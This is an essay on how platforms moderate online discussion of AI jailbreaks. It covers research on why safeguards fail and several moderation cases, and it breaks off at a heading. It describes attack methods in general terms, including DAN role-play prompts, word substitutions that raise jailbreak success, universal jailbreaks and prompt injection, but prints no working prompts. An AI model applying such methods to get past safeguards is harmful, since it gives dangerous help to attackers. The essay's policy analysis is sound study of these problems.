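# Moderating Online Discussion of AI Jailbreaks and Safety Failures

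## What people discuss and who decides whether they may

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to do something its developer meant it to refuse, such as explaining how to build a weapon. People have posted jailbreaks on public forums since soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and they use the same forums to document and argue about other ways AI models go wrong. Whoever runs a forum has to decide which of these posts can stay. This is difficult because a single post can warn users and push the developer to fix the problem while also giving a working method to someone who wants to hurt people.

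People in computer security had a similar dispute over software bugs decades ago and mostly settled it through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a bug tells the software's maker privately before telling the public. How well this approach suits AI models depends on how they fail.

### Why safeguards fail

A safeguard is anything meant to stop an AI model from giving harmful help. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models, names the common kinds in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026): training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. Some companies also try to detect and ban malicious users. Because any one of these can fail, developers now combine several, which the International AI Safety Report (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

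The weakness starts with how developers train a language model. They first train it on an enormous body of text, from which it gains all sorts of knowledge and abilities, including dangerous ones. They then use far less material to train it to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two features of this process. The first is competing objectives, which arise because developers train the same model to be both helpful and safe, and a prompt can make those aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalization, where a model's abilities extend beyond its safety training, so it can understand and answer kinds of requests that developers never trained it to refuse.

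In the spring of 2023 they tested attacks built on these two ideas against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing. They found attacks that worked on every request. Both models are long obsolete, but *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still starts from the same two-part explanation.

Wei and colleagues also predicted that making models larger would not solve the problem, and later measurements support them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compared models' capability with how well they resisted attackers in a public contest. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Robustness depended more on how much work the developer had put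 into defenses. AISI's testers broke the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. One took ten minutes with a method that was already public, while the other took more than seven hours and required a new method.

In both cases they were looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. This is more serious than a single bad answer from a chatbot. Xander Davies of AISI, speaking in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared it to a recipe that a user can follow repeatedly to get accurate, harmful information. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

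The best defenses have since become much harder to break. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran an automated search against four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find an attack that succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5 the answer was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the search found nothing, and FAR.AI put the cost above $14,000. That result covers only the attacks in FAR.AI's toolkit. Days later Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mentioned a universal jailbreak that had drawn help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI.)

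### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

An ordinary security bug is a mistake in code. A programmer corrects the faulty lines, the company ships an update, and anyone can check that the old attack no longer works. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a faulty line of code. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explained in an early comparison of the two that a machine-learning model's behavior comes from data rather than a programmer's logic, and that a patch often fixes only part of the problem while costing money or reducing performance. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, add that the fix may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or even redefine its purpose.

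OpenAI's own rules reflect this view. In April 2023, it launched a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws (Pringle, 2023). The rules exclude jailbreaks on the ground that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and OpenAI asks people to report them through a separate form. Its second public bounty, for safety problems, also excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI periodically runs private campaigns on particular dangers such as biological weapons (OpenAI, 2026).

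Variants of known jailbreaks are another problem. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the jailbreaks then in circulation against a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023. About 71% of them now worked less than a tenth of the time, so OpenAI had clearly acted against them. But when the researchers changed one word in ten in the most effective remaining jailbreaks, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. The better-defended models of 2026 would be harder to jailbreak this way, but some developers still leave old vulnerabilities unfixed. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

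People disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has argued against disclosure programs for them because fixing them takes long, cross-disciplinary work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims can be partly right, because a filter can stop people from using a family of prompts while leaving the model behind it as vulnerable as before. Outsiders may struggle to confirm that such a filter works, since a company can change a hosted model without telling anyone. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in May 2026 that AISI had taken six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

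A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, whereas a software bug tends to belong to one product. In September 2026 a guest on a CyberScoop podcast, *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, described jailbreaks that researchers had found on small open-weight models and that transferred directly to the most advanced systems. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model's files, so its maker cannot repair the copies already released. Someone who finds a jailbreak may therefore have several companies to tell, and for some copies of a model nobody can act on the report. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, classes universal jailbreaks as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". It is not settled who should coordinate. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI listed attacks that transfer between models among their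 open questions in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

Many of the failures that people discuss are not security problems in the ordinary sense. A model that treats one group of people worse than another, for example, has not leaked data or let an intruder in. Cattell and colleagues therefore prefer the wider word "flaw", which covers any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope of the model's design. They also point out that users expect a model to make mistakes, so a single mistake is rarely worth reporting. The maker of a spam filter learns very little from one spam message in an inbox but a great deal from an easy method for getting any message past the filter, and spammers can learn just as much from that method.

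### From DAN to code repositories

The best-known early jailbreak came from Reddit. *Elon Musk voice Concerning*, published in the newsletter Garbage Day in February 2023, traced it to an r/ChatGPT user who had asked ChatGPT the previous December to play a character named DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Other users rewrote the prompt as it stopped working and reached version 5.0 within about two months. Their aims were mostly modest. One showed off a joke about a tomato that DAN had told and ChatGPT had declined to tell. Some hoped to uncover opinions they believed OpenAI had suppressed. They also suspected that OpenAI's staff read the forum and blocked each prompt as it rose to the top, which, if true, would have made r/ChatGPT an unofficial reporting channel.

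Between December 2022 and December 2023, Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources on Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. The forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which Reddit has since banned, gained 12,800 members in six months. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Reddit and Discord supplied most of the jailbreaks until August 2023. After that, about three quarters came from websites such as FlowGPT, where users share prompts of all kinds.

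Discord nonetheless remained important. *PrompTrend* (2025), which tracked jailbreaks across online communities, found that 43% of them appeared there first. It also collected jailbreaks from Reddit and the code-sharing site GitHub. Those from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time against the models tested, and those from Reddit and GitHub succeeded even less often. By then academic papers had become another source of jailbreaks, and many people who find them now publish on X.

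### A ladder of specificity

"Discussing jailbreaks" covers very different kinds of posts, and much of the argument over moderation comes from people having different kinds in mind. It helps to sort posts by how much usable information they give the reader. Suppose a public library runs a chatbot to recommend mystery novels and forbids it to reveal their endings.

1. Saying that a failure exists: "I got the library's chatbot to tell me who did it."
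2. Describing the failure's general type: "It gives endings away once you turn the conversation into a game."
3. Publishing a working prompt. The post contains the exact words, ready to copy.
4. Posting the harmful output. The post contains what the chatbot wrote, namely that the gardener did it with the sundial.
5. Asking for or offering help against a named target: "My neighbor Ruth is on chapter nine. Who will help me get the ending so I can slip it under her door?"

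Researchers have stopped at different rungs. For their strongest attacks, Wei and colleagues described the idea but left out the prompts, to make misuse harder while the developers worked on the problem. That is rung 2, although they printed some weaker prompts in full. Shen and colleagues went to rung 3. They acknowledged that their collection could help people misuse models, but judged that raising awareness mattered more and committed to sharing the collection with other researchers. They had informed five organizations beforehand, and one had acknowledged the message by the time they submitted the paper.

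The ladder orders posts by specificity, which is only part of what makes them dangerous. The tomato joke is on rung 4 and harmed nobody, while a universal jailbreak for biological weapons on rung 3 could do enormous damage. The boundaries between rungs are also unclear. A skilled reader may be able to turn a good description on rung 2 into a prompt, and an author can black out most of an output and still prove that the model produced it. Barton-Cooper did this in October 2025 when he privately reported a universal jailbreak to xAI with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and he received an automated reply.

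### Who takes part and who decides

Hobbyists write much of what appears on the forums, for fun or because refusals annoy them. Researchers study these posts and develop their own attacks, some for universities and nonprofits and some under contract to the developers. Journalists test chatbots and publish the results. In February 2023, screenshots of a Washington Free Beacon reporter's question to ChatGPT about racial slurs spread across Twitter and drew a reply from Elon Musk. People and organizations that a model has harmed need to show its output to prove their case. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its evidence included articles that ChatGPT had reproduced word for word. Cattell and colleagues observe that the suit drew attention partly because of the newspaper's money and reach, which smaller injured parties often lack. A public post may be the only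 way for those parties to be heard.

Criminals and terrorists are also interested in jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used them and that the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram trains its members to use them. A moderator usually cannot tell from a username which kind of person wrote a post, let alone who will read it.

Authority over these discussions is split among platforms, volunteer moderators, AI companies and governments. A platform's staff write its general rules and can remove a whole community. On Reddit and Discord, volunteer moderators make most of the daily decisions within those rules. AI companies can't delete posts on sites they don't own, but their terms of use generally forbid users to probe for harmful outputs, and they can close the accounts of people who do. They can also require participants in private bounties to keep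 their findings secret. Legislators decide what counts as a crime and who is liable for damage. Governments sometimes act on the model instead of the discussion. In 2026, the US government reportedly had access to Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak.

All of them face the question of which posts about AI failures a public forum should allow, and when. Those who favor restrictions argue that platforms should remove working jailbreaks, and if necessary the communities that trade them, because anyone can use a published method and developers may fix the flaw late or never. Those who favor open discussion answer that publicity warns users, lets outsiders check companies' claims about their safeguards, and gives developers a reason to fix flaws. A third group wants whoever finds a flaw to report it privately first, then publish once the developer has fixed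 it or an agreed delay has passed.

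## How platforms and forums have handled jailbreak discussion

Platforms have mostly handled jailbreak discussion under rules they wrote for other purposes. Reddit used a rule about breaking its website. GitHub relies on a policy for software exploits. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, had no written rule when it made its best-known deletion. As a result, it is hard for later posters to tell from these decisions what they may post.

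### Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

On December 18, 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had about 229,000 members according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site. Visitors found a short notice that the community had violated Rule 8. In the version that Reddit filed with California's attorney general in 2024, Rule 8 forbids users to "break the site" or interfere with its normal use.

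Some posts in the community clearly broke a different rule. WIRED magazine found a thread titled "gemini nsfw image generation is so easy", where users traded ways to make Google's Gemini change people's clothes in photographs. Mwende (2025) retold WIRED's findings for a Kenyan newspaper in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. One user posted a photograph of a woman in a sari and asked others to remove her clothes and put her in a bikini, and another user replied with the altered image. After WIRED alerted Reddit, its safety team removed the request and the image.

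Explaining why Reddit had removed the posts, a spokesperson told WIRED that the site's rules "prohibit nonconsensual intimate media, including the behavior in question". That prohibition is in Rule 3, which covers privacy. The spokesperson also confirmed that Reddit had banned the community. Reddit cited a different rule for the ban, the one against breaking the site.

WIRED's alert may have caused the ban, but Reddit did not say that it had. Mwende did not give a date for the alert in the article, which appeared on December 24, six days after the ban. Reddit removed the two posts individually, which suggests that the community was still open at that point, though Reddit's staff can also delete material from a community they have already closed.

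Other explanations are speculation. Some users guessed that jailbreak prompts might interfere with Reddit's deals to supply data to companies such as OpenAI. PiunikaWeb described "what looks like a coordinated effort" by several platforms, but its main evidence was that X had changed its terms in the same week.

Reddit's choice of rule matters because r/ChatGPTJailbreak also contained a lot of material unrelated to undressing women. If Reddit had cited Rule 3, members could have inferred that a forum for text jailbreaks would be acceptable as long as it kept such images out. Citing Rule 8 gave them no such guidance, because Reddit didn't explain in its notice how a prompt for another company's chatbot interferes with the normal use of Reddit. When Reddit clarified Rule 8 in 2026, it said the spirit of the rule had not changed. It highlighted changes concerning bots that fail to identify themselves,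 unauthorized scraping and automated account creation, but none concerning jailbreaks.

Reddit handled an earlier case more narrowly. In February 2018 it banned r/deepfakes, where users shared pornography with other people's faces added to it. Vice reported that the community had almost 90,000 subscribers. Reddit acted under its rule against involuntary pornography, which it separated that day from its rule on sexual content involving minors. It left several related communities open, including r/SFWdeepfakes, which kept to clean videos, and r/FakeApp, which was named after the software people used to make deepfakes. Reddit had banned sharing the images but still allowed people to discuss the tool. Even so, DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* quoted a user who suspected that Reddit had acted because of press attention, much as people would in 2025.

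One person on X said that r/ChatGPTJailbreak had received no warning. Reddit's rules don't guarantee one. Communities that repeatedly break the rules "may also be subject to warnings or bans", and Reddit can take milder steps, such as labeling a community as adult content or quarantining it, which puts a warning in front of visitors. According to an automated message from Reddit, which a moderator of another community reposted in *The Great Silencing of Reddit is in full swing*, Reddit tells moderators the reason for any action against their community and gives them six months to appeal. The moderators of r/ChatGPTJailbreak may therefore have received a fuller explanation than the public did.

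Reddit rarely closes a community for reasons like these. In the second half of 2025, it attributed 76.7% of its community bans to spam and 98.4% of the remainder to a lack of active moderators, which leaves fewer than four bans in every thousand for all other reasons. The ban did not affect most jailbreak discussion on Reddit, because r/ChatGPT, where the DAN prompt first appeared, stayed open.

### X's terms of service

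Two days before Reddit's ban, X announced new terms that would take effect on January 15, 2026. The summary in X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) mentioned only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". Pliny the Liberator, a well-known author of jailbreaks, pointed out a more specific clause in the terms themselves. Under this clause, any attempt to bypass the platform's controls is misuse, including through "'jailbreaking', 'prompt engineering, or injection'", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them. The equivalent list in X's 2024 terms did not contain this wording.

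The clause is narrower than the general crackdown on jailbreaking that PiunikaWeb described. It appears in a list of things users may not do to X's services, which include the chatbot Grok. A user who jailbreaks Grok on X breaks the terms and can lose their account. But posting about a flaw in Anthropic's Claude is not an attempt to bypass X's controls, even if the post contains a working prompt. X might remove such a post under another rule, but this clause gives it no obvious grounds to do so.

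The distinction is less clear for posts about Grok. Explaining in general terms how Grok failed is different from making it fail, though X could argue that publishing a working prompt helps others bypass its controls. People can also question Grok by tagging it in a public post, so a single post can be both an attack on the system and a demonstration to readers. The new terms also make users responsible for the prompts they write and the outputs they obtain. A researcher who tests Grok and publishes the result therefore has more reason to worry than one who tests a competitor's model and publishes on X.

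X replaced the January terms on October 9, 2026. Its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) begins with changes to how it handles disputes. There is no sign that X dropped the jailbreaking clause, but the wording quoted here comes from the January version.

The newer terms also affect what a user can do after losing an account. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and summarizes them by machine, people in the European Union and Britain can challenge some of X's enforcement decisions through its internal complaints process or under local law. Most other users who want to sue must do so in Texas, and they have one year to bring a federal claim.

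### GitHub's policy on exploits

GitHub faced a similar question about software in 2021. That March, its parent company, Microsoft, disclosed a set of flaws in the Exchange email server, called ProxyLogon. Hacking groups backed by the Chinese state were already using them to break into servers around the world. A security researcher uploaded code demonstrating how to exploit the flaws, and GitHub removed it. GitHub said its acceptable use policies did not allow exploit code for a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively exploiting (The Hacker News, 2021).

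Many researchers objected, and some suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft because it had left up similar exploits for other companies' products. Others replied that GitHub had removed exploits for other companies' products too, according to SecurityWeek. GitHub had never said precisely when an exploit became unacceptable, so neither side could cite a clear policy to settle the matter.

On April 29, GitHub published a draft of its new rule, and its post *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) invited researchers to comment. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) described the review as a direct result of the Exchange removal. The draft would have banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". This wording worried people who publish exploits for research, because attackers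 can use anyone's published code in an attack.

GitHub published the final version of its policy on June 4, after a month of comments and conversations that helped shape it, according to *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). GitHub now explicitly allows "dual-use" material, which can serve both attackers and defenders, and assumes that people who post it mean well. It reserves the right to step in when abuse is very widespread and attackers are using GitHub itself to deliver an exploit or malware in an ongoing campaign. Even then, it usually just requires people to log in to see the material, and removes it only as a last resort. Project owners can appeal.

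Under this policy, GitHub would have had a weaker case for removing the Exchange code. Attackers were exploiting the flaws, but GitHub would also have needed to show that they were using its site to carry out the attacks. Removal depends on how attackers are using a particular copy, and the danger of the information alone is not enough.

GitHub wrote this policy for software, but a collection of jailbreaks fits the idea of dual-use material fairly well. A file of prompts in a repository doesn't deliver malware, and people can use it to test a model as well as to misuse one. Pliny has long kept a public collection of jailbreaks on GitHub, and academics routinely post the code for their attacks there. PiunikaWeb wrote in December 2025 that GitHub was "pulling repositories" but named none. The policy offers less protection to tools for making sexual images of real people, because GitHub separately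 prohibits projects that promote using synthetic media for that purpose.

### Discord, Hugging Face and volunteer moderators

Discord is harder to describe because most of its discussion happens in separate servers, many of them invitation-only. In 2025, its community guidelines barred users from spreading malware, compromising accounts, networks or systems, and sharing sexual images of people without their consent. A server where people trade prompts for making fake nude images of their classmates would clearly break these rules, while one where people try to make a chatbot swear probably would not. The guidelines were less clear about serious text jailbreaks, since it is debatable whether persuading a chatbot to answer a question counts as compromising a system.

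Discord can warn or suspend individual users, who can appeal, and it can close whole servers. In January 2018, shortly before Reddit banned r/deepfakes, Discord closed a server that shared deepfake pornography. But its staff may never see a small private server unless somebody reports it. After the Reddit ban, PiunikaWeb reported that former members were moving to Discord.

Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets, can restrict access to material without deleting it. A dataset's owners can also "gate" it, requiring people to identify themselves and accept conditions before downloading it. The Allen Institute for AI did this with WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks for training and testing safeguards, while Shen and colleagues' collection has been available there without gating. As of 2025, Hugging Face's content policy prohibited sexual content made without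 the consent of the people it depicts, but the site openly hosted jailbreak datasets for research.

The best-known dispute on Hugging Face began in June 2022, when Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on millions of posts from a 4chan board notorious for racist and extremist content. He had let the model post on the board without telling other users it was a bot. Hugging Face at first left the model up but disabled the feature that let visitors try it on the page, then later cut off access altogether. Requiring users to request access might have satisfied people who wanted to study the model, but it would have done little about anyone who had already downloaded it.

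Reddit's volunteer moderators can add rules for their own communities but can't allow what the sitewide rules prohibit. A community about an AI product can ban jailbreaks entirely, allow people to describe them but not post them, or welcome them. In 2023 r/ChatGPT had a "Jailbreak" label that users could attach to their posts. If moderators remove a post, its author normally has to appeal to those same moderators. Reddit can overturn their decision but doesn't have to.

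Reddit's volunteer moderators removed more than 81 million posts and comments in the second half of 2025, for reasons that included bad formatting and straying off topic. Automated tools carried out 68.6% of those removals. A filter for the word "jailbreak" is easy to set up, but it treats a warning about a jailbreak the same as a request for one.

### LessWrong and Roko's basilisk

LessWrong's most famous moderation decision came more than a decade before ChatGPT and did not involve jailbreaking. It concerned a thought experiment about a future superintelligent AI, which a user named Roko posted in July 2010. He suggested that such an AI might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped create it, because the expectation of punishment would give them a reason to help. People who had never considered the idea would have nothing to fear, since the threat could not have influenced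 them. If the argument worked, reading the post would put a person at risk. The thought experiment became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills people who look at it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, responded angrily, deleted the post and banned discussion of it. He had no written rule to cite, and users had no formal way to appeal. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not believed Roko's argument was correct. He objected that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself apparently thought could harm anyone who read it. He also worried that someone might develop a better version. Some readers had also found the post distressing.

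Yudkowsky treated the post as an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. But the argument was doubtful, and people could not easily check it without being able to read it. The deletion also made the idea famous. Journalists wrote about the basilisk for years, often suggesting that LessWrong's members believed in it, and members could not respond properly on their own site. LessWrong lifted the ban in 2015 and now has a page explaining the argument and its history.

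LessWrong and the EA Forum, a related site for people interested in doing good effectively, now leave most decisions about hazardous information to authors, though moderators can still remove a post. The usual advice in both communities is to show a worrying draft privately to a few people who know the subject before publishing it. Relying on authors works best when they are cautious and know whom to ask, and it offers little protection against someone determined to publish. Neither site forbids discussion of jailbreaks. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz posted a long collection of jailbreaks on LessWrong, including the prompts, and moderators left it up.

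| Case | Rule or ground | Reason given | Notice and appeal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, r/deepfakes, 2018 | Involuntary pornography | Sexual images made without consent | Public post about the new rules | Related communities without pornography |
| Reddit, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, 2025 | Rule 8, breaking the site | None beyond the rule | User reported no warning; moderators can generally appeal within six months | r/ChatGPT and other AI communities |
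| X, terms of January 2026 | Misuse of X's services | Preventing interference with the services | Announced a month ahead; appeal rights vary by region | Discussion of other companies' models |
| GitHub, Exchange exploit, 2021 | Acceptable use policies | Attackers were exploiting the flaws | Led to public consultation on a new policy | Most exploit research |
| Hugging Face, GPT-4chan, 2022 | Platform's own judgment | Potential for harm | Restricted in stages | Copies already downloaded |
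| LessWrong, Roko's basilisk, 2010 | Founder's own judgment | Possible harm to readers | No formal appeal; ban lifted in 2015 | Discussion on other sites |

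## The case for restricting discussion

Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak without publicly arguing that jailbreaks are too dangerous to post, but people had worked out most of the case for this view before chatbots became common. The argument starts from the claim that some true information helps attackers more than defenders. A public post gives that information to people who could not have found it themselves, and nobody can take it back once they have it. A platform can slow the spread with fairly little harm to everyone else. If all of this is true, the platform should take the post down even if its author meant well.

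A separate argument for restriction applies to posts that contain no jailbreak. Developers train new models on text from the internet, so public writing about AI misbehavior may make later models more likely to misbehave.

### True information that helps attackers

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011), a philosopher then at Oxford, catalogued the ways true information can do harm, sorting them partly by what the reader receives. In a data hazard, the details are dangerous, as with the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. Sometimes just learning that something is possible helps an attacker. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to information that is already public. People who want to do harm have many methods to choose from, and singling out a good one saves them the search.

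Bostrom's other three categories, which are less obvious, are template hazards, where people may copy a bad example; signaling hazards, where a message may reveal something about its sender; and evocation hazards, where a vivid account may provoke a reaction that a dry one would not.

A jailbreak post can pose several of these hazards at once. The exact words of a working prompt are a data hazard, and a good description of the method can be an idea hazard. Reposting a prompt can also create an attention hazard, even if it was already on Discord, which is a common excuse for reposting. Most of the jailbreaks that *PrompTrend* collected from online communities rarely worked, so a thread where fifty people confirm that a particular one still works helps an attacker.

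Bostrom did not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information. He thought the best response to a hazard was often to do nothing, and he warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The attempt to suppress Roko's basilisk backfired in much the same way. The typology helps a moderator see how a post might do harm, but the moderator still has to decide whether removing it would help.

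### Readers who could not have found the method

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, replying that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe suspected that these arguments did not transfer well to AI.

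They ask whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or got it from each other without the publication. They also ask whether attackers could use the knowledge, which depends on whether attackers would read and understand the publication and how much else they would need.

The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". The zone is wider when the publication takes little skill to use. Ready-made code for attacking software, for example, extends it to "script kiddies", people who run attacks that others have written.

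A working jailbreak prompt takes very little skill to use, since the reader only has to paste it. This is the best reason for treating prompts differently from descriptions. A description mostly helps people who already have some skill at breaking models, while a prompt also helps people who have none. But a person who can use the prompt may still be unable to act on the model's answer. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent still needs the chemicals, a place to work and considerable skill, whereas someone who wants a threatening message to send to an ex needs only the text. The argument for restricting prompts is therefore stronger for some harms than for others. How often attackers take prompts from forums is a separate question.

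Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common defense of publishing that someone else would soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, each could excuse a release that none would want as a general practice. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" A platform is better placed than a single author to act on the answer, because its rule applies to everyone who posts there.

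### Whether AI is like software

Publishing can still be worthwhile if it helps defenders enough. To judge this, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates carry the patch to users. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system in each building, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

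Shevlane and Dafoe expected many AI risks to be more like the locks. They described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognize each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that software for detecting fakes would solve the problem, because attackers can train their systems to evade it and screening everyone's calls would be expensive and intrusive. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They considered only the effects on security, and said that decisions about publication should also account for the wider benefits of openness.

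One objection is that Shevlane and Dafoe wrote this more than two years before ChatGPT. Their examples involve people using AI to exploit social habits, whereas a jailbreak exploits a flaw in the AI product. The developer of a hosted chatbot controls it and can add a filter in one place, much as a website's owner can correct its code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. By Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, then, a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot looks more like a software bug than a faked voice.

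The objection holds for many ordinary jailbreaks, but it is weaker for open-weight models and for flaws that a filter only partly covers. Ease of repair is also a stronger reason to tell the developer than to tell everyone else before the developer has acted.

### One publisher is enough

A moderator can restore a wrongly removed post the next morning, but hundreds of people may already have copied a dangerous prompt that was wrongly left up. Repairing the model doesn't fully undo the damage either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that attackers could use a published jailbreak to harvest dangerous information before the developer responds, and the attackers would keep that information afterward.

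It matters who decides to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can act for everybody. They assumed that all members want what is best for everyone and differ only in judgment. Even so, the group will act too often, because the most optimistic member decides.

Suppose ten people independently discover the same dangerous jailbreak, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to post. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65%. In general, if N people each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The chance of publication rises to about 88% with twenty people, and it is still about 40% with ten people if each person's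 error rate is cut to 5%.

These figures depend on the errors being independent. Members of one forum read the same posts and pick up the same attitudes, so they will tend to be wrong together. If all ten always reached the same verdict, the risk would fall back to 10%. The figure for a real community is probably in between, and nobody has measured it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose ways for people who could each publish dangerous information to make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their reasoning, though that may be impossible when the information itself is the danger. They can demand stronger evidence of safety as the number of people who might publish grows. Or they can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote, an institution or even an arbitrary member of the group. The paper shows that letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias toward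 publishing, though it doesn't recommend this. In a more practical example, a group of scientific journals agreed in the early 2000s to screen papers for information that people could easily misuse. A platform's rule against posting working jailbreaks could serve a similar purpose.

The obvious counterexample is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against releasing them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may historically have done more good than harm, but reply that people may remember its successes better than its failures. They also suggest that the vote might include outsiders, many of whom would have backed Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, objects that people bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

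The same arithmetic can also lead moderators to delete too much. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem arises whenever any one person can block something useful. If ten moderators can each delete a valuable warning, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a dangerous post, the warning has a 65% chance of being deleted. A forum that wants the benefit of collective decisions should therefore not let each moderator delete posts alone. Restoring a deleted post is easier than recalling a published one, but only if somebody notices the mistake.

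### What it costs to slow a post down

A platform has options between leaving a post alone and deleting it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can release their findings without the code, or share some material only with other researchers. A moderator can similarly ask the author to remove the prompt and leave the rest. Readers would still learn that a model's safeguards had failed, and roughly how, but they would lose the ability to reproduce the result. That loss matters a great deal to another researcher but very little to a parent deciding whether a child should use the chatbot.

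Slowing the spread of a jailbreak prompt can also be useful if the developer is working on a fix, because fewer people will see the prompt while it still works. The benefit shrinks if the developer never repairs the flaw, or if readers can find the same prompt on another site within minutes.

The claim that restricting discussion has few drawbacks is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Bostrom himself observes that policies for restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders have good reason to be skeptical when insiders ask for secrecy. An AI company benefits when embarrassing posts about its product disappear, whether or not the posts are dangerous. Bostrom also describes a "norm hazard", in which people who keep making convenient exceptions to honest reporting may weaken the habit of honesty in general. Moderators who begin by removing instructions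 for making weapons could end up removing any post with "jailbreak" in the title.

The drawbacks of restricting discussion stay small only if the rule is narrow. The argument for restriction is strongest for the exact text of a universal jailbreak that still works and gives serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. It gives little reason to close a whole community where most members are trying to get a chatbot to swear.

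### Discussion as training data

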